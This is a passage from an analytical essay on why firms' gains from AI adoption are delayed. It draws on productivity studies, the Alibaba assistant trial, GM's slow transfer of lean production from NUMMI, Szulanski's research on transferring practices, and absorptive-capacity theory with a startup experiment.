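The first method compared plants that used different amounts of AI but were similar in size, industry, equipment, management and other respects. A plant whose AI use was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much plants typically differ from the average) had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the inputs that produced it. Well-run plants probably adopt AI first, which would make AI look better than it is, so the true loss could be larger.

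To deal with this problem, the researchers used an instrumental variable, something that affects how likely a plant is to use AI but should not otherwise affect its productivity. Their variable was whether the plant's manager had named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using AI. With this method, the estimated loss was 44% per standard deviation of AI use.

That figure applies only to the plants that used a lot of AI only because they did not face a shortage of expertise, about 3% of the sample. These plants were more likely than average to belong to a firm with several plants and to spend heavily on cloud computing. But they were much less likely to keep most of their information in digital form, so they may have had poor data for an AI system to learn from. The estimate excludes plants that would have adopted AI anyway, which probably had the most to gain.

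The 44% estimate is uncertain even for this group, because the method divides one small difference by another. In the version for labor productivity, plants that reported no lack of expertise produced about 6% less value than similar plants and used only 0.08 standard deviations more AI, which implies a very large effect. If managers who complain about a lack of AI expertise are more ambitious or better informed, their plants would do better for reasons unrelated to AI, and the estimate would be far too large.

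The researchers checked for this in workshops that make small custom orders and in firms with a single plant. In both groups, reported expertise had no clear relation to AI use or productivity. This is reassuring, but the direction of the effect is much more believable than its size.

The comparison of the same firms over time also showed a loss, of about 2% per standard deviation between 2012 and 2017. Using the instrumental variable again, McElheran and colleagues found that AI led plants to hold more half-finished goods, buy more industrial robots and cut jobs. These changes are what one would expect from firms in the middle of a difficult transition, and poor accounting would not explain the increase in half-finished goods.

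Firms that used AI early later grew faster. Between 2017 and 2021, employment at firms whose AI use was one standard deviation higher rose by about 0.8% relative to others, while employment in the whole sector fell by 1.5%. Labor productivity also grew faster, but only by about 0.3%, much less than the earlier loss. These figures leave out firms that closed, so they probably overstate AI's benefits. The data are therefore good evidence of a fall but weaker evidence of a recovery, and McElheran and colleagues could not determine when AI's benefits began to outweigh its losses.

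Almost all of the estimated loss came from plants at least 25 years old, where adopting AI also led managers to abandon practices that had been working. Fewer plants reviewed their performance figures with frontline workers, and fewer workers knew the production targets. Many factories had taken such practices from lean production and used them to learn about problems that only the people on the line could see. Using earlier studies' estimates of how much such practices raise productivity, the researchers calculated that abandoning them explains roughly half of the older plants' losses.

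That calculation relies on the same doubtful instrumental variable, so "half" is a rough guess. But AI could plausibly do damage this way. For example, a plant might install a system to predict machine failures and drop the weekly meeting where workers reported odd noises. It would then lose more than expected, because managers also used the meeting to learn what else was going on in the plant.

### Letting AI run several steps in a row

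An AI agent can take over several connected tasks at once, which AT&T's switches could not, so complementarity could work in the agent's favor. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a series of steps in a fixed order. A person can do a step by hand, or let AI do it and check the result. If AI does several adjoining steps, the person checks only the last one. If the result is wrong, AI starts again from the first of those steps.

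The human time this takes is the time for one check divided by the probability that AI gets every step right. The paper gives a three-step example, shown here in minutes.

| Step | Doing it by hand | Checking AI's work once | Chance that AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and AI should do the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three, it succeeds about 26% of the time (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), so the person makes about four checks of four minutes each, and the total falls to 15.6 minutes. Giving AI the second step saves time, even though AI usually gets that step wrong, because a person who did it would also have to do or check the first.

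The order of the steps matters too. In another of the paper's examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. The firm should give AI the two it does fairly well if they are next to each other, but use no AI if the good and bad steps alternate. Counting the tasks that AI can do is therefore a poor way to predict how much a firm will gain.

This helps explain why the new process is so valuable to the pump manufacturer. The agent can read an invoice, compare it with the order and assign the cost to an account, but the clerk phones the warehouse partway through. If the warehouse records deliveries every day, the agent can do its work without interruption.

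However, the model's assumptions about checking are too optimistic. They are that a person can tell from the final result whether every earlier step was right, and that a failed attempt wastes only the time needed to check it. Both are fairly close to true for a programmer who runs a finished program against a good set of tests. But someone looking at an approved invoice can't see whether the valves arrived, and if the agent has already paid the supplier, the firm can't just try again.

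Demirer and colleagues also compared their model with data on where people use AI. They combined estimates of which tasks AI can do with records of what people used Anthropic's Claude for. They put the tasks in order using documented business processes and, for a wider range of occupations, a language model. AI did adjoining steps much more often than chance would predict, and people were more likely to use it for a given step in jobs where it also did the neighboring steps. The data don't measure how much people gain from using AI, so the claim that gains are largest when AI can run adjoining steps still rests on their model.

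The model also implies that better AI may do little for a firm until the AI crosses a threshold. In a two-step example, the firm at first uses no AI, then uses it for the easier step, and gives it both steps only when it has become very reliable. Each reorganization makes further improvements in AI more valuable. Demirer and colleagues compare this to the J-curve, but the model explains only the late gains and not the early losses. Its firm always picks the best arrangement immediately and for free, so costs never rise as AI improves. The losses in American factories came from the time and expense of reorganizing, which the model leaves out.

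Speeding up some steps can also just move the delay to later steps. Johnston and colleagues cite another paper from Demirer's group, which found that large gains on individual tasks turned only partly into more finished work, because people later in the process remained a bottleneck. *Queue & AI* (2026) cites similar research on organizations, in which AI sped up early work and added to the load on later stages. If the pump manufacturer's agent goes through a month of invoices overnight, someone may have 600 exceptions to handle the next morning.

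### Alibaba's best service staff

An experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba suggests that even a modest tool can disturb work it wasn't meant to change. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which ran in January and February 2024 and studied an assistant for customer service staff. The assistant looks like a point solution. It read customers' messages and suggested what the problem was and how to solve it, and staff could send, edit or ignore the suggestion. It was not an agent, since it took no action itself.

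Alibaba randomly gave the assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 customer-service staff, all with less than a year in the job. On average, staff who had it identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster, and their customer ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. Customers were just as likely to come back within three days with the same problem, probably because the assistant did not give staff any new powers to solve it.

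The effects varied widely around the averages. Ni and colleagues divided the staff into five groups by their ratings in the previous four weeks. They estimate that access to the assistant raised the lowest-rated group's ratings by 0.81 and lowered the highest-rated group's by 0.28. The highest-rated group's customers also became slightly more likely to return with the same problem.

The researchers suspect that the assistant disrupted how the best staff divided their attention. Staff typically handled two or three chats at once. When the top group used the assistant, they spent an estimated 27% more time away from a given chat, though the estimate is imprecise. Their replies slowed by 9%, with the slowdown coming later in the conversation, after the assistant had done its work. More customers also came back within ten minutes. When these staff left a chat, they went to one that was just beginning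 about half the time. They may have been starting new conversations faster than they could finish the old ones.

Ni and colleagues looked for other explanations and found little support for them. The top group did not receive noticeably different problems or worse suggestions, and it used the assistant less than the other groups did. They describe their evidence as consistent with disrupted work, not as proof of it.

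The effect on ratings may be smaller than it looks, because people tend to do worse after an unusually good month anyway. Ratings for top staff with the assistant fell by 0.16, from 4.01 to 3.85. For the assistant to have caused a drop of 0.28, similar staff without it would have had to improve, which would be surprising for people chosen for their high ratings. The estimated gain for the lowest group may also be too large, because people tend to do better after an unusually bad month. The slower replies are probably better evidence of disruption, since the researchers did not use reply times to form the groups.

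Alibaba gave the assistant to all its service staff the day after the experiment ended. Ni and colleagues recommend that managers introducing such a tool consider how well each person already performs, and tell top performers if their work is getting worse.

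## What failed transfers of lean production show

General Motors took more than twenty years to copy lean production from Toyota, although it partly owned a California factory that used it. Lean production is a set of complementary routines for building cars with little stock, few defects and constant small improvements. GM had plenty of money and machines, so its trouble shows that a firm needs more than these to adopt a method that works elsewhere. A firm that wants to embed AI agents at many sites may have some of the same trouble.

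### How the routines fit together

In a lean plant, parts arrive shortly before workers need them. This saves the cost of storing them but leaves no spares to replace a bad part, so the plant has to find defects early. At Toyota, the workers on the line do this. A worker who sees a problem pulls the "andon" cord to call for help, and can pull it again to stop the line.

Workers can use the cord well only if they understand more than their own task. Toyota trained each worker to do six to eight jobs, according to *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014). It also taught workers statistics and how to run experiments, and made teams responsible for improving the process. Toyota defined each job in minute detail, down to which hand should pick up each bolt. Toyota kept its suppliers for years and often let them design the parts,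 specifying only the outside dimensions and what each part had to do.

The parts of GM's old system also fit together. In the 1960s and 1970s, a worker might tighten the same few bolts every 60 seconds for eight to ten hours. Supervisors and engineers decided how to improve the line, and a separate department inspected the finished cars. GM bought parts mainly on price, usually on one-year contracts, from as many as eight suppliers per part. If GM had adopted only Toyota's delivery schedule, one late truck could have stopped a plant.

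### The same workers under a different system

In 1984 GM and Toyota set up a joint venture, New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), in a Fremont, California, plant that GM had closed two years earlier. It had been one of GM's least productive plants, with unexcused absences that often exceeded 20% and more than 1,000 unresolved union grievances. In a 1993 study of NUMMI by the management scholar Paul Adler, Joel Smith recalled that workers at the old plant had warned each other not to show the next person how to do their work, because management would then give both jobs to one of them.

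Toyota rehired the entire union leadership, and 99% of NUMMI's first assembly workers had worked at the old plant. Helper and Henderson report that NUMMI still became about as productive as Toyota's Japanese plants and built cars of similar quality. This makes it hard to blame GM's problems on American workers or their union, or to credit Toyota's success to Japanese culture. However, the returning workers may have been unusually willing to change because they had just seen their plant close.

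NUMMI's managers had promised not to lay anyone off, but many workers doubted them. In 1987 and 1988 the plant ran at less than 65% of capacity, which gave managers a good reason to break the promise. Instead, they sent the workforce to training classes, took back work such as painting from contractors, and put surplus workers on teams that planned production of the next model. Union officials then started suggesting ways to cut costs.

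### What GM could and could not copy

Jeffrey Liker, a professor and longtime consultant to GM, told the radio program *This American Life* about a GM vice president who wanted another plant to look like NUMMI. The vice president ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and copy everything in the pictures. The manager immediately saw that this was crazy, because the pictures would not show motivation or a good relationship with the union.

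Other attempts went further but still left out something important. GM's plant in Van Nuys, California, introduced some of NUMMI's practices but improved much less, and GM soon closed it. At a parts plant in Trenton, New Jersey, which Helper visited in 1990, managers invited suggestions and trained workers to track quality. The workers submitted many suggestions and carefully filled out the quality charts, but management hadn't assigned anyone to read them. The workers felt betrayed and soon went back to their old ways. Some other plants installed the andon cord, but supervisors yelled at workers who pulled it.

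The cord is easy to install, but a written rule can't cover every case in which a worker should pull it. Stopping the line for a popular model could cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit, so managers have to trust that the worker has good judgment and isn't just looking for a break. The worker has to trust that managers won't punish an honest mistake or use a good suggestion to eliminate somebody's job. Helper and Henderson call this understanding a relational contract, an informal agreement that nobody could fully write down or enforce in court. People keep it because they expect to go on dealing with each other.

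GM's workers and suppliers had good reasons to doubt its promises. In 1984, while the company was asking the union to accept teams and joint problem-solving, a leaked memo suggested that it planned to use the new contract to cut jobs. After losing nearly $5 billion in North America in 1991, GM announced that it would close 21 plants and eliminate 74,000 jobs. New managers then demanded that suppliers bid again for all their contracts. By then much of GM understood what Toyota was doing, and the losses had persuaded people to change, but the same losses made it harder for GM to keep promises to workers and suppliers.

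It took GM until well into the 2000s to put most of Toyota's practices in place across the company. The practices spread largely through managers who had trained at NUMMI or at Saturn, GM's own experimental car company, and gradually moved to other parts of the firm. By the time GM went bankrupt in 2009, its share of the American market had fallen to 20%, from 46% in 1980, Helper and Henderson report.

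It is hard to say how much of the delay mistrust caused. Helper and Henderson rely on interviews and earlier studies of one company, and they acknowledge that they can't fully separate mistrust from GM's failure to understand or explain the new practices. GM's managers also spent much of the 1970s denying that Toyota had any real advantage. But the contrast between NUMMI and Trenton is good evidence that workers share what they know when managers respond and keep their word, and stop when managers don't.

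### GM's robots

GM also tried to solve its problems with automation. Between 1980 and 1985 it spent more than $45 billion on acquisitions and automation, which exceeded the combined value of Toyota and Honda. Repenning and Kieffer (2025) recall in *A case study to consider for AI adoption* that robots sometimes painted each other instead of the cars, or welded the doors shut.

Repenning and Kieffer, who teach at MIT, think GM's chief executive, Roger Smith, made two mistakes. He automated work he did not understand, including many small adjustments that workers made without telling their managers, and he tried to replace whole systems at once. Toyota began with jobs that were dangerous or physically exhausting, ran small trials, and used what it learned from each round in the next. Repenning and Kieffer recommend that firms introduce AI the same way, starting with boring work that varies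 little.

This is sensible advice for tasks that a firm can automate without disrupting other tasks. But small trials can mislead when several changes help only when made together, as with the invoice agent and the warehouse's daily records. NUMMI opened with nearly the whole system in a plant that had been empty for two years, while Van Nuys adopted it in pieces. GM's robots may also have failed partly because they were not yet good enough, since robots later became standard in car plants.

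### Szulanski's study of 122 transfers

GM is a single company with an unusually bitter history, so its experience can't show which obstacles are common. In *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, Szulanski (1996) looked for common obstacles in eight companies, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. The companies identified 122 attempts by one unit to copy a practice from another. These involved 38 practices, such as software development procedures and methods of working out what each activity costs. Szulanski excluded anything that one person could do alone, so the practices were close to routines as Nelson and Winter described them.

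For each transfer, he sent questionnaires to the unit that already had the practice (the source), the unit that wanted it (the recipient) and a third party involved in it. He received 271 replies, a response rate of 61%. Asking all three was a good precaution because a source and a recipient may remember the same transfer very differently.

Stickiness is the difficulty and cost of moving a working practice from one part of an organization, or one firm, to another. Szulanski thought that cost alone would be a poor measure, because nobody knows what the same transfer would have cost if it had gone smoothly. He asked instead whether it had missed its deadlines, gone over budget or disappointed the recipient. Another 42 questions covered problems at four stages:

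1. Initiation. The firm finds a need and a practice that might meet it, and decides whether to go ahead.
2. Implementation. The source and the recipient prepare for the change, up to the first day of use.
3. Ramp-up. The recipient starts using the practice and deals with unexpected problems until the results are satisfactory.
4. Integration. The practice becomes routine.

He then measured nine possible barriers. One was causal ambiguity, which means that people can't say exactly why a practice works. In the questionnaire, he asked, for example, whether people could explain a failure even after it had happened, and whether the manuals precisely described what workers did. Another barrier was a lack of absorptive capacity, a unit's ability to recognize, take in and apply outside knowledge. He asked, among other things, whether the recipient had the necessary skills and knew who could solve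 problems. To measure motivation, Szulanski asked whether each side saw a benefit in steps of the transfer such as planning it or training staff.

The analysis weights the nine barriers and the stickiness measures so that the two weighted totals correlate as strongly as possible. The correlation was 0.87. A barrier with a larger weight contributed more to the barrier total.

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
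| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | 0.53 |
| Causal ambiguity | 0.34 |
| Difficult relationship between source and recipient | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| Unsupportive organization | 0.10 |
| Practice is unproven | 0.09 |
| Source does not seem reliable | 0.09 |
| Source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| Recipient is bad at retaining new practices | −0.25 |

Szulanski concluded that a lack of knowledge did more to make transfers fail than the jealousy, turf wars and resistance to outside ideas that managers usually blamed. He counted a difficult relationship between source and recipient as a knowledge barrier, because a recipient learns an unwritten practice by asking the source many questions, which is hard when the two units barely speak.

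The negative weight at the bottom of the table is odd, since it means units that were bad at keeping up new practices had less trouble. The companies reported on each transfer only four to eight months after the recipient began using the practice, and Szulanski suggests that units good at keeping practices going were still holding on to their old ones at that point.

The ranking is less certain than the table suggests. The main analysis could use only 87 of the 271 replies because many people had skipped questions about the outcome. When Szulanski left those questions out, he could use 142 replies. The same three barriers still ranked highest, but the order of some of the smaller weights changed. The study also includes few abandoned transfers because they were hard to find. If people most often abandon a transfer because one side refuses to cooperate, the study underestimates the importance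 of motivation as a barrier.

Some of the questions about barriers also resemble the questions about stickiness. A source that couldn't easily explain its results counted as a sign of stickiness, for example, which is very close to causal ambiguity. This would produce a correlation even if one did not cause the other. (A source's reluctance to share knowledge also counted as stickiness, so the overlap doesn't all favor the knowledge barriers.)

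Motivation clearly mattered more in Sialkot, where cutters discouraged owners from using the new die. But a die is easy to understand, so ambiguity could explain little there. Szulanski's companies had volunteered for a study of transfers and considered transfers a priority, which probably made their units more willing than most. And at GM the relationship was bad partly because the two sides wanted different things, so a lack of knowledge can't always be clearly separated from a lack of motivation. Companies that replace a clerk with an agent will often face both problems.

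### Copying exactly before adapting

If people don't know why a practice works, they don't know which parts they can safely change. Sidney Winter (Nelson's co-author) and Szulanski (2001) drew on this idea in *Replication as Strategy*, about companies such as McDonald's that run many similar outlets. They argued that such a company should experiment until it has a model that works, then stop changing it and copy it on a large scale. Szulanski and Winter (2002), in *Getting It Right the Second Time*, advise managers to copy the existing practice exactly and modify it only once the copy is running.

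The main benefit of exact copying is that managers can still use the original, or "template," to find faults. If a new plant does everything the old one does and gets worse results, its managers can compare the two step by step. If they have already changed five things, they can't tell which change did the damage, or whether two changes that are harmless alone are interfering with each other. *How to Replicate Success*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the chipmaker Intel copies so closely that it uses the same paint on the walls of all its chip plants.

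Several studies support the advice, though none is a randomized experiment. In *Overcoming stickiness*, Szulanski and Jensen (2004) followed the transfer of marketing practices at Rank Xerox for eight years and found that using a working example as a guide made transfers easier and helped persuade people that the practice worked. In *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, Jensen and Szulanski expected that adapting a practice would make it easier to transfer across borders, but adaptation made it harder in their data on 122 transfers. Some units may have adapted a practice because they were already having trouble with it.

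In *Reproducing Knowledge*, Winter, Szulanski and colleagues (2012) studied a large American franchise that sells photocopying and office services, and linked the failure of outlets to inaccurate copying of the franchise's practices. They followed nearly 2,500 outlets that opened between 1991 and 2001, of which 111 closed. Here too, cause and effect may be reversed, because the owner of a struggling outlet has more reason to try something new.

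D'Adderio (2014) points out in *The Replication Dilemma Unravelled* that exact copying also delays improvements, fits local conditions badly and can provoke resistance. In a three-year study of an electronics company that was moving production of a computer server to another site, she found that staff both copied and improved, shifting the balance between the two over time. According to Organizations and Markets' *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* (2009), Anna Jonsson and a co-author argue that IKEA never froze its model in the way that Winter and Szulanski recommend. Gupta, Hoopes and Knott, in *Redesigning routines for replication*, add that a firm may have to redesign a routine before using it somewhere completely new.

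Exact copying is therefore a good starting point when the new site resembles the old one and nobody fully understands the practice. It could not have worked at GM because managers there, though willing to copy NUMMI exactly, had no way to reproduce the trust of NUMMI's workers.

### A prescribed way of using AI at Gap

Firms are now trying to spread ways of working with AI, and one experiment shows that this can go badly. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) studied 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. in 194 pairs. Each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the company. To prevent generic answers, every item had to include a number or name something specific, such as a system or a group of people. All the pairs had Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

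Half the pairs could work however they liked. The other half had to follow a protocol in which they met in a video call, talked through the plan so that the software could transcribe it, and asked Copilot to write a first draft from the transcript.

Pairs told to use the protocol scored an average of 10.68 out of 22, compared with 15.63 for the others. Only 71 of these 97 pairs produced a document, compared with 93 of the 97 other pairs. Of the 165 people in the protocol group whose answers showed what they had done, only 37 had followed the instructions. Another 77 had been unable to meet their partner, and 51 had met but used Copilot separately.

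Farach and colleagues suggest that the protocol left less time for writing and had an assistant that didn't know the company write the first draft. The task depended on knowing which systems and people mattered in a particular department. Two colleagues who share that knowledge have little reason to say it aloud, so the transcript may have left out much of it.

The experiment is seriously flawed because everyone using the protocol worked in the afternoon and everyone else worked in the morning. Farach and colleagues calculate that the effect of ordinary afternoon tiredness would be too small to explain the gap, but their calculation doesn't rule out other problems, such as a bad network connection. Pairs that followed the protocol properly averaged 12.5, hardly better than the 12.3 averaged by pairs that couldn't meet. Either the protocol didn't help even when pairs followed it properly,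 or something else held back the whole afternoon group.

An AI model graded the documents and tended to prefer long ones, and the protocol group wrote less. Adjusting for length reduces the gap from about five points to 3.3. That is still large, and the protocol plausibly did some harm, but the exact figure is unreliable. Copilot was also used as an assistant, not an agent, and the protocol was not a proven practice from another firm. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what is lost by imposing a procedure on people than about what is lost by moving an agent.

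### What becomes cheap to copy

Agents have one great advantage over the people GM was trying to retrain, because a firm can copy an agent's working instructions to another site in seconds, at almost no cost. The firm can run the same experienced agent in every office on the same day, whereas GM needed two decades for managers who had learned the system at NUMMI and Saturn to spread through the company.

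Some of the ramp-up problems that Szulanski asked about largely disappear for work that the agent does itself. He asked whether people had left after being trained, so that the recipient had to hire and train replacements in a hurry, and whether some people had turned out to be poorly qualified for their new role. But he also asked whether the recipient's environment had turned out to be different from the source's, forcing the recipient to make unforeseen changes, and copying the agent's instructions does not prevent that.

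Suppose the pump manufacturer has ten plants, each with its own accounts office. It spends 60 working days getting the new invoice process to work at the first plant. If people did the work, each of the other nine plants would need 15 days to teach the staff and 25 days to fit the process to local suppliers, records and exceptions. The total would be 60 + 9 × 40, or 420 days. An agent would not need the 15 days of teaching, so the total would be 60 + 9 × 25, or 285 days, about a third less.

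If the plants already worked much the same way, so that fitting took only five days, the total would fall from 240 days to 105, less than half. These figures are illustrative, but they show why easy copying helps a firm most when its sites are already alike. The professional-services firm with dozens of versions of one process would gain much less until it had reconciled them.

Yahoo was an early example of a firm writing down local knowledge for agents. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes how the company turned its rules for developing software into 87 "skills", packages of instructions that an agent can load when needed. In a survey of 67 engineers, the average reported saving was 2.6 hours a week, with no significant difference between business units. That suggests the skills were useful beyond the teams that wrote them. But 67 people are too few to rule out large differences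 between units, and the engineers were estimating their own savings.

Good instructions are also hard to write. Bakal, who applies Szulanski's findings to agents, cites two studies of giving agents files that describe a software project. The files cut agents' running time by 28% in one study, but in the other they made agents less likely to succeed and raised costs by more than 20%. A firm that writes instructions carelessly can spread a mistake to ten plants at once, although it can correct the mistake just as quickly.

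Winter and Szulanski's advice is easier to follow with agents than with clerks, because two copies of an agent can have the same model and instructions, while two clerks never work in exactly the same way. If the agent works at the first plant and keeps failing at the second, the cause is probably in the second plant's records, suppliers or staff. The firm would need to test the agent on many invoices, because it can act differently when it does the same task twice. But the instructions are only part of the template. At the first plant, the agent may be succeeding because someone in the warehouse answers its questions within minutes, which nobody thought to write down.

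The firm must also gain the trust of the people at each plant. An employee who notices that the agent has approved a bad invoice is in much the same position as a Toyota worker deciding whether to pull the andon cord. Reporting the error takes time, may annoy a manager who is proud of the agent, and helps improve a system that could replace the employee. The firm can take an afternoon to give every plant a button for reporting errors, but someone has to read the reports, which Trenton's managers failed to do. Staff may also not believe a promise that nobody will lose their job until the firm has kept it when business is bad.

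## What a firm must already know to use AI agents

The barrier with the largest weight in Szulanski's study was the recipient's lack of absorptive capacity, the ability to use outside knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal argued in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) that this ability depends mostly on what a firm already knows. If that holds for AI, two firms can buy the same agent and get very different results, and a firm that knows too little may not see why it should buy one.

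### How knowledge builds on knowledge

People learn by linking new ideas to old ones. Cohen and Levinthal cite a study in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second one, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP.

A firm's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of what its employees know, because they also have to understand each other. Suppose the pump manufacturer hires an AI specialist. The specialist knows what agents can do but not that the warehouse enters late deliveries on Fridays, while the clerk who knows this has no idea that it matters to an agent. Cohen and Levinthal argue that the same person must have some of both kinds of knowledge, which takes experience inside the firm. They therefore doubt that a firm can quickly buy absorptive capacity by hiring people, paying consultants or acquiring another company.

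They also describe a trap they call "lockout." A firm that has not invested in a fast-moving field can't tell which news is important, so its low opinion of the field doesn't change. Catching up also gets more expensive, because each advance builds on the last. The firm may then stay out for good, and at each point its decision looks sensible given what it knows.

Under Nelson and Winter's rule, firms search for improvements when their results disappoint them. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that a firm with a lot of expertise also searches when profits are good, because it judges itself partly by what technology has made possible. That may be why some managers have been looking for uses for AI while others haven't.

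### The equation

Cohen and Levinthal had already put the idea into an equation in a 1989 paper on research and development (R&D). The technical knowledge that a firm gains, z, is:

z = M + γ(θR + T)

- M is the knowledge the firm produces through its own R&D.
- R is the knowledge that all its rivals produce through theirs.
- θ is the share of the rivals' knowledge that leaks out, from 0 to 1. Patents and secrecy lower it.
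- T is useful knowledge from outside the industry, such as university research.
- γ is the firm's absorptive capacity, the share of all this outside knowledge that it can use, also from 0 to 1. It rises with M.

R&D therefore helps a firm twice, by producing knowledge and by letting the firm use other people's. Suppose a firm's rivals produce 100 units of knowledge, of which half leaks out, and universities add 50. The outside knowledge comes to 0.5 × 100 + 50, or 100 units. Two firms with different histories face the same 100 units. (The values are illustrative.)

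| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Own R&D (M) | 20 | 5 |
| Absorptive capacity (γ) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Outside knowledge it can use | 60 | 10 |
| Total (z) | 80 | 15 |

Firm A does four times as much R&D as Firm B but gets six times as much knowledge from outside. If the outside knowledge available to both firms doubles to 200 units, Firm A's total knowledge rises to 140 and Firm B's to 25, and the gap between them widens from 65 units to 115. Aghion and Jaravel (2015) draw the same conclusion about countries in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*. Countries near the frontier benefit from new knowledge, while those with little absorptive capacity fall further behind.

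The gap depends on how hard the outside knowledge is to learn. When anyone can use it without special expertise, a firm's own R&D makes no difference to γ. If γ were 1 for both firms, Firm A would end up with 120 units and Firm B with 105.

Much of what Cohen and Levinthal say makes outside knowledge hard to use applies to agents, even though agents seem close to this easy extreme because anyone can instruct them in plain English. Knowledge is harder to use when it isn't tailored to the firm's needs, changes quickly, or hasn't been written down. A general-purpose agent has no information about valves from this supplier until someone provides it, and advice on how to use agents goes out of date within months.

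Cohen and Levinthal tested the theory on 1,719 business units of American manufacturers, using R&D spending from 1975 to 1977. They couldn't observe how much knowledge a firm absorbed, but they reasoned that if firms do R&D partly to learn, they should do more of it where useful outside knowledge is harder to learn. The results roughly matched this prediction. R&D was higher in industries that drew on basic sciences such as physics, whose findings aren't tailored to a firm's needs, than in industries that drew on most applied sciences. Computer science was an exception among the applied sciences, perhaps because it was advancing so fast.

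The test is indirect, and firms don't do laboratory research on tasks like paying suppliers. But Cohen and Levinthal also thought that production experience helps a firm recognize and carry out ways to automate production. For agents, M is probably best understood as all the effort a firm has put into understanding its own work and trying out AI.

### Taking knowledge in and putting it to use

In 2002 the management scholars Shaker Zahra and Gerard George divided absorptive capacity into two parts. Pedota (2026), in *Minds and machines*, explains that "potential" capacity is the ability to acquire and understand knowledge, and "realized" capacity is the ability to transform and use it. If the pump manufacturer's managers take a course and can then explain what an agent is, the firm has gained potential capacity, but it has no realized capacity until the agent is handling invoices.

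To use an AI agent, a firm has to know where one would help. That takes some knowledge of what agents can do and detailed knowledge of how the work gets done. Someone who knows the work only from a procedures manual would miss the time clerks spend on exceptions.

The firm also needs someone who can judge the agent's output. When the agent approves €400 for freight, only a person who knows what the buyer agreed to can tell whether that was right. The firm can easily lose this knowledge, because the people who have it are often those whose work the agent takes over.

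Finally, the firm needs processes and data that the agent can read. Pedota reviews research on AI and knowledge and finds that firms need to know how to collect and organize data, adjust AI systems, and coordinate departments around them. Pedota also interviewed experts at eight firms that had put AI at the center of their business. These interviews are a good way to learn what heavy users of AI think matters, but they can't show that other firms fail because they lack it.

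### Showing startups where to use AI

The best evidence on the first of these needs comes from *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), an experiment with 515 startups. The researchers tested whether firms gain little from AI because they don't know where to use it, which they call the "mapping problem." They ran the experiment in autumn 2025 in an online training program for startups at the business school INSEAD.

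All the startups had the same tools and technical training. Each got tools and credits worth about $25,000 and three hours of training a week, according to *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, Buteau's summary of the paper. The startups differed in what they studied at a weekly one-hour workshop. One group of 260 covered ordinary business topics, such as working out who their customers were. The other 255 studied how particular firms had reorganized around AI, including FazeShift, which had automated all eight steps of collecting payments from customers. The researchers randomly assigned startups to the two groups after sorting them by continent, how far along they were and how much they already used AI.

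Startups that saw the case studies found 44% more uses for AI than those that didn't, or about 2.7 more per startup. Both groups used AI about equally for research and writing. The difference was largest in product development, strategy and automating whole workflows, where a firm has to change more of its work to benefit. The case-study group also completed 12% more tasks and was 18% more likely to gain paying customers. Its revenue was 1.9 times as high as the other group's.

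These results are impressive, especially since both groups had the same AI, but some are more reliable than others. Founders reported their own uses of AI, and the workshops explicitly encouraged them to apply it across the firm, according to the plan the researchers registered as the program began, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025). Some of the 44% may therefore reflect this encouragement, or a greater readiness to report uses, more than new knowledge.

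The revenue figure is probably the least precise. The gains were largest among the top tenth of startups, and only about a third had any revenue at the start, so a few big successes could move the average a lot. One startup went from nothing to $40,000 and four paying customers during the ten-week program, according to Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* The registered plan listed revenue as a secondary outcome. The primary outcomes were uses of AI, an index of progress, and whether the startup was still operating six months later. The researchers could not yet know the last of these when their paper came out in March 2026.

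The researchers also estimated that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. This is not separate evidence, because 26% compounded over 2.7 uses gives the same factor of about 1.9. The estimate is also valid only if the workshops raised revenue solely by leading startups to use more AI, but founders could have picked up other good ideas from the case studies.

The startups that saw the case studies wanted 39.5% less outside capital, or about $220,000 less, while their demand for labor did not change. But the researchers measured what founders expected to need, not what they raised or spent. One case study described a startup that used AI to delay raising money from investors. Founders who had just heard that story might name a smaller sum even if AI had not made their own firm cheaper to run.

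A lack of technical skill doesn't seem to have held the startups back. According to *The Mapping Problem*, thinkingaides' detailed blog post on the paper, neither founders with technical backgrounds nor startups that were further along at the start gained more than others. Everyone had technical training, though, so the experiment can't show that a firm would manage without it.

The result partly supports Cohen and Levinthal's theory. What a firm knew about using AI made a large difference to what it got from the same tools. But an hour a week was enough to supply that knowledge, which is much faster than the slow accumulation they describe.

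An established firm could show its managers the same case studies but would probably gain less from them. Nielsen reports in *Redesigning Workflows for AI* that the median startup in the experiment had a team of four. A founder in a team that small knows nearly all of the firm's work and can change it over a weekend. At the pump manufacturer, an accounts manager who returns from a workshop with ideas has no authority to change how the warehouse works.

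The experiment also didn't test whether firms could judge AI's output, because the researchers counted completed tasks without measuring their quality. Thinkingaides points to a startup that used an AI agent as a clinical affairs specialist to plan trials, and worries that no expert checked the plans. In the experiment's data, a bad plan would still count as a use of AI and a completed task, and any harm from it would probably appear well after ten weeks.

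### Which established firms use AI

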